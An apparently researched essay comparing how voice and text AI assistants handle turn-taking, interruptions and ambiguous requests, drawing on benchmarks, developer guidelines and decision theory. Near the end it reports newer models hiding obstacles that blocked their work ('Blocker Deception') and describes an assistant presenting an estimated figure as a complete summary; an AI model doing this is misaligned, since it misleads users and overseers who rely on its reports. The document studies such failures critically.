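*D2* (2026) turns half-duplex models into full-duplex ones that process sound in short pieces. Its model started to reply an average of 0.52 seconds after the user finished when the pieces were 80 milliseconds long, and 0.71 seconds after when they were 320 milliseconds long. It took its turn in at least 99 per cent of cases. These figures come from Full-Duplex-Bench, which also tests whether a model responds to interruptions and whether it avoids taking the turn when the user pauses or when a backchannel from the model would be enough. *An LLM Is All You Need*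 (2026) lists 353 samples for pauses but 55 for backchannels, so small differences in the backchannel results mean little.

When a user interrupts, a voice assistant needs to stop at the right moment and then take account of what the user said. *EchoChain* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for measuring when a model stops and resumes without testing whether its next words reflect the interruption. A model could stop promptly when the user says "no, Saturday" and then keep talking about Friday. In *FD-Bench*, Peng, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on 1,200 simulated interruptions, and all three sometimes failed to respond to them.

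Users can also wait much longer for a reply than the system's own timestamps indicate. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, played the same recorded lines to three agents that negotiate freight prices. GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex model, began to answer after 0.8 seconds by its own timestamps, but the listener heard the answer after 2.4 seconds, mostly because the audio had to travel to OpenAI's service and back. The other two agents, built from separate components for recognition, reasoning and speech, took 2.6 and 3.1 seconds. Using a tool added about a second for all three.

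In the same test, when the simulated carrier said "ok" while the agent was talking, the two agents built from components sometimes took it as acceptance of the price. This led to a registered agreement in 3 of 15 calls for one and 2 of 15 for the other, but in none for GPT-Live. The numbers are too small to rank the systems, and all the lines came from one speaker. The mistake is still serious, because a registered agreement is a commitment in the outside world and "ok" was weak evidence for it.

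### When users change their minds

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six systems in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* on 100 requests recorded by 12 people and containing natural pauses, false starts and self-corrections. Five were speech models, and the sixth chained together a speech recogniser, a language model and a synthetic voice. To complete a task, a system had to call exactly the right tools with the right details.

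| | Delay before the answer | Interrupted the user | Called a tool early | Tasks completed | Tasks with self-corrections completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 6.9 s | 13.5% | 10.8% | 60% | 59% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 7.3 s | 14.1% | 17.9% | 49% | 47% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 4.3 s | 19.2% | 16.9% | 54% | 35% |
| Grok | 6.7 s | 25.5% | 41.6% | 43% | 29% |
| Ultravox | 8.4 s | 47.9% | 23.2% | 41% | 35% |
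| Chain of components | 10.1 s | 33.0% | – | 45% | 18% |

Starting work before the user had finished did not necessarily mean interrupting. Grok called tools early more often than any other system, but it interrupted about half as often as Ultravox, which tended to start talking too soon.

In one request, the user changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from 1 June to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the user finished and did not correct the search. The chain of components also searched for Rome, although it had waited until the user finished. Lin and colleagues explain that its recogniser may finalise a transcript before the correction arrives. Only GPT-Realtime handled the whole request correctly.

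The early search was harmless in itself, since Gemini could have searched again for Milan. But the benchmark would have counted the extra search as a failure even if the user got the right flights. Its scores may therefore underrate systems that make harmless early searches and then correct them.

Lin and colleagues call self-corrections the hardest challenge, but this is clearer for some systems than for others. GPT-Realtime did almost as well on self-corrections as on the whole test, and slightly worse on requests with pauses. The self-correction scores also appear to come from only 17 recordings, so the best system would have succeeded on ten and the worst on three. OpenAI has since released newer versions of GPT-Realtime, so current systems may do better.

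### Fillers such as "let me check"

Like an interpreter's stalling, a filler gives the assistant time without leaving the user in silence. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested what users think of fillers. With delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, spoken fillers significantly improved ratings of the response time, but did not significantly improve how competent or engaging the agent seemed, or whether people wanted to talk to it again. Loading icons and sounds made no significant difference even to the ratings of response time.

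A filler can also delay the answer. Ultravox used a filler in 88 per cent of its responses and started speaking after 3.9 seconds on average, 2.5 seconds before GPT-Realtime. But it usually called the tool only after the filler, and its answer came 1.5 seconds later than GPT-Realtime's. A better design would call the tool first and speak the filler while it runs.

Users draw conclusions from the assistant's wording. "Let me check" suggests that it has understood the question and is looking up the answer. If the system says this automatically whenever a reply is slow, both may be false. In the request about Rome and Milan, Ultravox interrupted the user to say "I'll update your passport number right away", which had nothing to do with what the user was saying at that point.

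The constructed examples below show what different responses would commit an assistant to if it gave them after "Book me a table for Friday":

| Response | What the user can conclude | If the user adds "no, Saturday" |
|---|---|---|
| A private draft | nothing | the system discards the draft |
| "Mm" | it heard something | nothing needs correcting |
| "Let me check" | it understood and is looking | the system has to search again |
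| "Let me check Friday" | it understood "Friday" | it should say that it is now checking Saturday |
| "I've booked Friday" | the booking exists | it has to cancel the booking, if there is one, and say so |

Souffleur's instructions are at the safe end of this range. While the user is audibly in the middle of a thought, the agent may say only "Mm." or "Go on."

*Thinking While Speaking* (2025) uses a fast model to talk and a slower one to reason. The fast model fills the time until the slower one supplies information. If the fast model gave its own answer first, the slower one might have to correct it. The paper cites evidence that repeated revisions reduce users' trust, especially in speech.

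A specific filler can still help the user notice a mistake. If the assistant mishears "Friday" as "Sunday" and says "let me check Sunday", the user can object before it books anything. If it says only "let me check", the user has no way to notice the error at that point.

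## Ambiguous requests to AI assistants: guessing, asking and acting

When a user types "Book me a table for next Friday", the assistant may not know whether they mean the coming Friday or the one after. An interpreter can wait for a German verb, but the assistant already has the whole request, so waiting won't help. It has to guess, ask, or find something to do that suits both dates.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, covers cases where a user may have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not". An interpreter can wait for a late "nicht" in a German speech, but an assistant will probably never get the missing word unless it asks. OpenAI wants its models to lean towards asking in such cases before they do anything with serious consequences.

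### Three kinds of unclear request

These constructed requests are unclear in different ways:

| | Request | What is open | A question that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Book me a table for Friday the 12th" | the time and the number of people | "What time, and for how many?" |
| Two readings | "Book me a table for two at seven next Friday" | the coming Friday or the one after | "Do you mean the 12th or the 19th?" |
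| Unstated purpose | "Find me a quiet restaurant nearby" | why it has to be quiet | "What's the occasion?" |

A missing detail is often easy to notice because it leaves a box empty on the booking form. "Next Friday" fills the box but has two meanings, and the user and the assistant may each notice only one. The ambiguity in the restaurant request is even harder to notice, because the words are clear and the assistant can run the search at once. But the right restaurant depends on why the user is asking. Someone planning a job interview needs privacy, while someone whose father is hard of hearing needs a room without music.

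*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes ambiguity, where the words allow several readings, from underspecification, where the user has left out something important. It counts a task as underspecified only if even an expert could not complete it successfully without the missing information. This limit is useful because nearly every request leaves something out. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an error message and writes nothing else, but almost certainly wants an explanation.

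### Detecting that something is open

A system can detect ambiguity by sampling several readings of a request. It has the model spell out the request in full ten times, with some randomness in the wording, and then work out an answer for each version. If six versions of the "next Friday" request lead to a booking on 12 June and four to a booking on 19 June, the request is ambiguous in a way that affects the booking.

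The system should compare the answers and not just the readings. "Is the museum open next Friday?" has the same two readings, but if the museum is open on both dates, every version leads to "yes" and there is nothing to ask. A common measure of how far the answers disagree is their entropy:

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

Here p(a) is the share of samples that led to answer a. The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. A split of six to four gives 0.97 bits.

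Answers can also differ because the model lacks the facts. To check, the system can choose one interpretation of the request and sample again. If the answers to "Is the museum open on 12 June?" still differ, the user's wording is not the cause, and the assistant should look up the opening hours.

Once the system has found a disagreement, it can estimate how much of it each possible question would remove:

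$$G(q) = H(A) - \sum_r p(r)\, H(A \mid r)$$

The sum runs over the replies r that the user might give to question q, and H(A | r) is the disagreement that would remain after that reply. Suppose the user hasn't given a time either, and the assistant thinks seven o'clock is 90 per cent likely and eight o'clock 10 per cent. Asking about the date would remove 0.97 bits and asking about the time 0.47, so the date is the better question. But bits don't measure consequences. Asking whether to sit indoors or outdoors might remove a whole bit, yet a wrong guess about seating would annoy the user much less than arriving in the wrong week.

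The main weakness of these methods is that they measure the model's uncertainty, so they miss ambiguity that doesn't make the model's answers vary. If the model reads "next Friday" as the 12th in all ten samples, the entropy is zero and the system doesn't ask which date the user means. Captioning systems that wait for two drafts to agree have the same problem. An unstated purpose is especially easy to miss. Ten rewordings of "Find me a quiet restaurant" may never mention that the user's father is hard of hearing, unless the system prompts the model for possible purposes. Vijayvargiya and colleagues consider that methods that leave the model unchanged need few resources but are less robust than training.

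### Why training can favour a confident guess

Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of single replies. A rater sees a request and two replies, and picks the better one. The rater is usually not the person who made the request and has to imagine what that person wanted.

Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to a request to book something for "next Friday", which 60 of them take to mean the 12th. One reply says "I've booked the 12th" and the other asks "The 12th or the 19th?" Those 60 prefer the first reply because the job looks finished and the question seems like a pointless delay. The guess wins by at least 60 to 40, and training on such ratings makes the model guess more often, even though the guess would have been wrong for the other 40 people.

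The alternative is to score a reply by the conversation that follows it. A second language model plays a user with a particular date in mind and continues the conversation, and the score depends on how it ends. In this constructed example, a correct booking scores 10, a correct booking after one question scores 9, and a booking for the wrong week scores 2:

| | Guessing the 12th | Asking |
|---|---|---|
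| 60 users who mean the 12th | 10 | 9 |
| 40 users who mean the 19th | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 9 |

Asking now scores clearly higher. If 95 of the 100 users meant the 12th, guessing would average 9.6 and score higher than asking, so a model trained this way does not learn to ask about everything.

The result depends on how realistic the simulated user is. Simulated users reply at once and always know the answer, but real users may not. The training conversations also tend to be simple. Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that when Maximillian Chen and colleagues trained models to clarify requests over several turns, each request was typically missing only one detail. A large programming task can have several gaps that depend on one another, and some become apparent only after the work has begun.

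### Coding agents with half the instructions

Programming is convenient for studying this because tests can check whether the code works. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used 500 issues (reports of bugs and requests for changes) from real software projects. Human reviewers had already confirmed that each issue contained enough information to solve it. The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o shorten each issue by leaving out much of the detail, such as error messages and code snippets.

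Each agent worked from the full issue, from the short version with no chance to ask questions, or from the short version with instructions to ask them. GPT-4o played the user and had the full issue and a list of the files that needed changing. If neither contained the answer to a question, it replied that it didn't have that information.

Asking questions improved the performance of all six models, by up to 74 per cent compared with working from the short version alone. When it asked, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its own score on the full issues, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59 per cent of its own and Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent. Asking didn't save work, as Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps when it asked and 65 when it did not.

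The agents asked because the prompt required them to. Otherwise they nearly always went ahead with whatever they had. In a second experiment, each agent received either a full or a short issue and could decide for itself whether to ask. A neutral prompt mentioned that it could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that asking was critical to success. The table gives the percentage of full issues on which the agent asked needlessly, and of short ones on which it failed to ask:

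| | Neutral: asked needlessly | Neutral: failed to ask | Strong: asked needlessly | Strong: failed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 44 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 81 | 36 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0 | 97 | 6 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30 | 31 | 4 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 57 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A stronger prompt affected how often the models asked questions more than how well they judged when to ask. Only Sonnet 4 improved in both respects. Llama ended up asking about nearly everything, while DeepSeek asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, which is hard to explain. Qwen never asked, although it programs about as well as Sonnet 4.

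These figures may slightly underrate careful models. The researchers counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would count as not asking. The short issues also had less detail than most vague reports from real users, which more often include error messages and bits of code. An agent would have less to ask about in a real report, but the missing information would probably be harder to spot.

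### Finding the right question

An agent may notice that something is missing and still ask the wrong thing. *QuestBench* (2025) tests this with reasoning problems that lack one necessary fact. In a constructed example of the simplest type, Anna buys four pens and a notebook that costs three euros, and the problem asks for the total. The model has to choose the question about the price of a pen over questions that would not help. These are the percentages of correct choices, without examples or special prompting:

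| | Logic | Planning | Equations | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |

The models did well on school mathematics, probably because it is easy to trace which number is missing. In the logic and planning problems, a model has to work back through many rules or moves to find the fact that everything else depends on. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step raised its planning score from 7.5 to 34.0 per cent, but its score on equations fell from 94.7 to 74.2. All of these models are old, and current ones reason far better and would probably do much better here too.

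There is seldom exactly one right question to ask about a real user's request. A question is useful if the user can answer it and the assistant can't easily find the answer alone. In the programming experiment, Llama asked vague questions, such as whether there were any existing workarounds, and got little information from the answers. DeepSeek asked overly specific questions about details of the code that a person reporting a bug would often not know. The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked how the program was supposed to behave.

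### When agents stop and when users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has figures from real use, mainly of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced ones in about 9 per cent. (A turn here is the stretch from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

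Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for both kinds of stop. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | | Why users interrupted | |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
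| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Unclear requests probably cause more than the about one stop in eight attributed to them, because a choice between approaches often depends on something the user never mentioned, such as whether speed matters more than simplicity. In nearly a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or corrections. A question from the agent might have made some of these interruptions unnecessary, although this category would also include users correcting ordinary mistakes.

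Claude stops more often on more complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude has some idea of when it is unsure. Anthropic adds that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. The data don't show what would have happened if Claude had carried on, so they cannot settle this. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and some stops may come from product features such as a planning mode.

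### What the newest models do

OpenAI describes a more selective approach in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model that came out later in 2026. The model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can ask a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it continues on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits before making consequential decisions. Guarini's interpreters did something similar when they translated Steinmeier's self-contained aside while waiting for the rest of his sentence. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the model asks or whether it asks at the right times.

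Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026, and the reactions suggest that the problem is far from solved. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He reports that most of the feedback was negative. This is one writer's impression of other people's reactions, so repeating the *Ambig-SWE* experiment with current models would be useful.

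Mowshowitz also quotes a seemingly contrary result. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 per cent on an alignment test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked for permission before acting. The two findings are compatible because asking "May I send this to the insurer?" protects the user against an unwanted action, but the model can ask this after misunderstanding the task from the start.

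### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

If an assistant answers the wrong question, the user can read the answer and ask again. If it acts on the wrong reading, the user may first have to undo something. One of OpenAI's examples is a request to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting promotional emails from the past six months. The model should offer to show a list of the newsletters before it unsubscribes and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The steps in such a task carry different risks:

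| Type of step | In the email task | If the assistant misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | finding newsletters the user hasn't opened | it has wasted some time |
| Reversible | archiving promotional emails | it can move them back |
| Draft for approval | listing the newsletters it would cancel | the user crosses some out |
| Hard or impossible to undo | deleting emails, or sending a message to someone | the user may lose something for good |

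An assistant can therefore do a good deal before it needs an answer. It can search, sort and prepare a list while "newsletters I don't read" is still vague. Showing the user the list is then a good way to ask what they meant, since they may find it easier to spot the one newsletter they want to keep than to define "don't read" in advance.

Some actions don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Archiving 3,000 emails is easy to reverse only if the assistant has recorded which ones it moved. A user can subscribe to a newsletter again, but OpenAI prefers steps that the assistant can reverse without the user's help. Even reading a web page can do harm. In another of OpenAI's examples, a page offers to check whether the user qualifies for a tax credit if the assistant puts the user's social security number in the web address. Opening that address could irreversibly expose the number.

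An AI assistant cannot take back an email it has sent, just as an interpreter cannot take back words already spoken. When a step cannot be undone, OpenAI suggests making a backup or doing a trial run first.

Irreversible steps are rare in current use. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents using its models and classed 0.8 per cent of them, about 8,000, as irreversible. Asking the user before each one would interrupt very little of the work. But almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. Agents that handle mail, payments or medical records would presumably take irreversible steps more often.

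An automatic check can also catch some mistakes without involving the user. On OpenAI's own benchmark of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 22.0 per cent of the time by itself and 4.3 per cent when a separate system reviewed its actions. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 2.4 and 1.8 per cent. The reviewing system can flag deleting a folder as dangerous, but it has no more information than the assistant about whether the user wanted the folder deleted.

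### What the developers' rules ask for

When a model is unsure what a user means in ordinary conversation, OpenAI wants it to give an answer that fits several interpretations or make a safe guess, and to state its assumptions and ask questions "as appropriate". The model should assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. When the model can take actions, the emphasis shifts to avoiding misunderstandings with irreversible consequences. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

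The most specific rule is that the assistant and the user should agree on a "scope of autonomy" for long tasks. The scope must have a time limit and cover what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and check. The assistant may not go beyond this scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. It also may not pursue goals that the user has not stated or clearly implied. For example, if a user describes a difficult situation with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague.

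Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation and judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid losing time waiting for people, such as asking a question while continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

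OpenAI and Anthropic agree on most of this and differ mainly in how they set the limits. OpenAI's scope is something like a contract that a program could check against the assistant's actions, and it is clear about money and time. It helps less with an unstated purpose, because nobody can write down a limit that neither side has thought of. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for such cases but depends on the model judging them well. Both documents describe the developers' aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

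### The case against asking too much

More questions do not necessarily lead to better work. When forced to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked the simulated user six on average, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, but got only slightly more information. It often searched for the files to change even after the user had told it which ones they were. Two extra questions per task would mean 20 more answers a day for someone who delegates ten tasks. The simulated user never lost patience, so the experiment cannot show how many questions a real user would tolerate.

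Questions also cause longer delays when the user isn't there to answer them. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. A user who starts a long task and leaves may come back to find that the agent stopped after two minutes to ask about a file name.

OpenAI raises the more serious objection that people who have to confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of confirming everything. They would then approve the one dangerous step along with the rest, so asking would not protect them. Some evidence fits this. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, an entry in a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, lists the steps that need the user's permission, including running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder. Users can switch off these permission requests. According to Anthropic,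 new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by their 750th session.

Anthropic's more favourable explanation is that experienced users have learned when to trust the agent and step in only when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns supports this, since people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But these are averages over many users, and some may well have switched off the requests because they were tired of them.

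### Assumptions and obstacles the user should hear about

An assistant can avoid many questions by stating its assumptions. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a model to plan and book a business trip to London and gives the dates, the airport and the area for the hotel. The model replies with a short list of what it will do, including limits the user didn't mention, such as looking for non-stop flights, spending no more than $4,000 and finishing within 24 hours. It then asks once whether the list is right, which is much quicker for the user than answering a separate question about each point.

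If a step is easy to reverse, the assistant can take it without waiting for a reply and tell the user what it assumed. For example, it might write, "I've put a hold on a table for the 12th, assuming you meant this coming Friday." The user then knows the date and can object. This works only if the user reads the message in time, so the assistant should put the assumption at the top of its message. It should not list every assumption, because the user would have to search for the one that matters.

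This approach also depends on honest reporting, which is a weakness of the newest OpenAI models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the problem under "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) is little reassured by this, because he already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned.

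A user might ask for a summary of sales in three regions when the file for one region is missing. The assistant could ask for the file, or summarise the other two regions and say that the third is missing. If it estimates the missing figure and presents the summary as complete, the user has no reason to ask about the third region and may pass the figure on. The request was clear, but the missing file created a choice between waiting for it and accepting a partial result, and the assistant made that choice without telling the user there was one.

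OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Developers who build other products on the same models may have to add such instructions themselves.

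## Choosing between speaking, waiting, open wording and asking

Interpreters and assistants can compare their options by estimating what each would cost on average. The estimate multiplies the chance of a mistake by the harm it would do, then adds what the option costs even if nothing goes wrong, such as a delay, lost detail or an interruption:

$$\text{expected cost} = p \times L + F$$

Here p is the chance of error, L is the cost of an error and F is the fixed cost.

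Interpreters rarely calculate anything like this. Pym argues in *Risk Management in Translation* that translators and interpreters manage risks all the time, but by feel. The formula is still useful because it shows which features of a situation should change the choice.

### A worked example

Suppose an interpreter at a small business meeting is whispering a translation to a buyer while the seller speaks German. Unlike a colleague in a booth, this interpreter can ask the seller a question. The seller has said "Wir werden Ihr Angebot" ("we will your offer"), and the interpreter is 80 per cent sure that the verb will be "annehmen" ("accept"). All the numbers are illustrative:

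| | Chance of error | Fixed cost | Total if an error costs 3 | Total if it costs 10 | Total if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking now: "We will accept your offer" | 20% | 0 | **0.60** | 2.0 | 20 |
| Waiting for the verb | 3% | 1 (delay) | 1.09 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Open wording: "We will respond to your offer" | 2% | 0.7 (lost detail) | 0.76 | **0.9** | 2.7 |
| Asking the seller | 0 | 1.2 (interruption) | 1.20 | 1.2 | **1.2** |

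An interpreter who waits may still mishear or forget part of the sentence. Open wording can also be wrong, for instance if the seller is about to say that the company will ignore the offer.

If an error does 10 units of harm, perhaps a few minutes of confusion, open wording is the best option. If it does 100, because the buyer is about to turn down another seller, the interpreter should ask. A quick repair, such as "sorry, we will consider your offer", might reduce the harm from 10 units to 3, and then it is best to speak at once.

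With these numbers, speaking now is the best choice when the penalty for an error is below about 3.9, open wording is best between 3.9 and 25, and asking is best above 25. Waiting is never best, because in this example open wording has both a lower risk of error and a smaller penalty for using it.

When "nicht" ("not") comes late, an interpreter in a booth can neither use open wording nor ask the speaker. If an error counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss is 1.3 for waiting and 2.0 for speaking, so waiting is better. This fits Guarini's interpreters, who rarely anticipated the "nicht". But if the audience complains about every pause, as at the European Patent Office, the delay might count as a loss of 2 instead of 1. The expected loss for waiting would then be 2.3, and speaking would be better.

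### What an answer is worth

Computer scientists have long compared acting with asking in this way. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from an email whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Here are some constructed values for each outcome, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

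| | The user wants an appointment | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 1 | 0 |
| Asking | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Doing nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth p on average, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p, and asking is always worth 0.8. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 25 per cent, act when it is above 80 per cent, and ask in between. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then act only at a higher probability.

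LookOut also had a counterpart to open wording. When it could not determine which day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week. When a program is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly.

Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it for a question q as

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = V_{\text{post}}(b, q) - V(b)$$

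The assistant's belief b gives a probability to each thing the user might want. V(b) is the expected value of the best action it could take now, and V<sub>post</sub> is the average value of the best action after hearing the user's answer to a question. The assistant asks only if V<sub>post</sub> exceeds V(b) by more than the penalty for asking.

In the business meeting, where an error counts as a loss of 10, the interpreter should not ask. Open wording reduces the expected loss to 0.9, so an answer could save at most 0.9, which is less than the 1.2 lost by interrupting. If the only alternative were to guess, an answer would save 2.0 and asking would be worthwhile.

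An answer also has no value if it would not change the decision, even if it is important news. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, describe a sweet factory with out-of-date prices in its records. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same. Correcting the price of maltose changes the recipe, so the maltose price is the one to ask about.

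Current agents have difficulty identifying which missing facts would change a plan. Tang and colleagues tested four language models on 43 planning tasks in which a simulated person knew facts missing from the records. The agents uncovered 39–52 per cent of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41 per cent of similar-sounding facts that did not.

Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat carefully tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons, without tuning. One exception was a guessing game with the largest penalty per question, where the method scored −0.96 and never asking scored 0. A perfect version of the rule would have asked nothing, so the model's estimate of how much the answers would help must have been too high.

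### Assistants that are unsure of the user's goal

Some researchers treat uncertainty about what the user wants as part of the assistant's task from the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows. The assistant's score depends on whether they achieve that goal, not on whether the person approves of a reply, so the assistant has a reason to find out what the person wants.

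*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot lets the person decide, and the person stops only the harmful action, the average is 6. If the person decides wrongly one time in five, the average is still 3.2. The benefit comes from the robot's uncertainty, since a robot that was sure the action was good would expect no benefit from letting the person decide.

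Laidlaw and colleagues tried assistance games in the building game Minecraft. The assistant helped build a house without seeing the plan, which was one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possibilities. It reduced a simulated builder's actions from 200 to 158 and increased the finished share of the house from about 71 to 80 per cent. It also significantly reduced the number of actions real people took. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

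An assistant can therefore learn as much from a correction as from an answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of asking first with that of acting and learning from any correction. In the business example, asking carries a penalty of 1.2 every time, whereas speaking first carries a penalty of 3 only in the fifth of cases that need repair, or 0.6 on average.

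On household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, their method satisfied 56–59 per cent of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, the method asked less when users could correct its answers. But language models played the users in both tests, and in the second they were set up to correct any answer that missed the intended meaning, which real users do less reliably.

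### Where assistants differ from interpreters

Interpreters in a booth usually cannot use the last option in the table, asking the speaker. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) points out that people overhearing a conversation cannot ask for clarification and can only guess at what the speakers mean. Interpreters are in a similar position, although they are much better prepared. An AI assistant takes part in the conversation, so it can usually ask the user directly.

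The loss from asking a question depends partly on what the assistant can do while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the loss due to delay from the loss due to interrupting the person and taking their time to answer. If delay made up 0.7 of the 1.2 lost by asking in the example, an assistant with other useful work could ask at a loss of only 0.5. Asking would then lose less than open wording even if the loss from an error were 10. The paper also finds that an agent with more independent work can be better off asking sooner. But a person who supervises several agents can answer only one question at a time, so each question may hold up the others.

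Assistants can also search for the answer, for example in a calendar or old emails. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 60 per cent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance falls to 17 per cent after one failure and 8 per cent after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. At some point, asking is better than searching again.

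For an assistant, waiting usually only adds a delay. If a user has typed "next Friday", waiting leaves the chance of error at 20 per cent. When the penalty for an error is 10, the expected penalty for waiting is 3.0, which is worse than guessing. An assistant can sometimes learn more by watching the user, as in Minecraft, but only while the user keeps working on the task.

If an assistant keeps working while the goal is unclear, the answer may come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at different points in a task and measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tasks with unclear goals, the success rate was 40 per cent without the information. It was 78 per cent when the agents received the information a tenth of the way through, 50 per cent when they received it three tenths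 of the way through, and 39 per cent when they received it seven tenths of the way through.

Information about missing input, such as which data to use, helped less at the start but lost its value more slowly. Gulati and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the earlier work depends on the missing fact. An agent that lacked only one file can often keep the rest of its work, but nearly all of that work may be useless if the user wanted a different report. There were few tasks of each kind, so the exact percentages are less reliable than this general pattern.

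An interpreter's hedge makes the speaker sound unsure, but an assistant that says "I think you mean the 12th" expresses its own uncertainty, and the user can confirm or correct the date. This reduces the expected harm from a wrong guess by making a correction more likely. It works only if the assistant saves "I think" for when it is unsure, because users will learn to ignore a phrase that appears in every reply.

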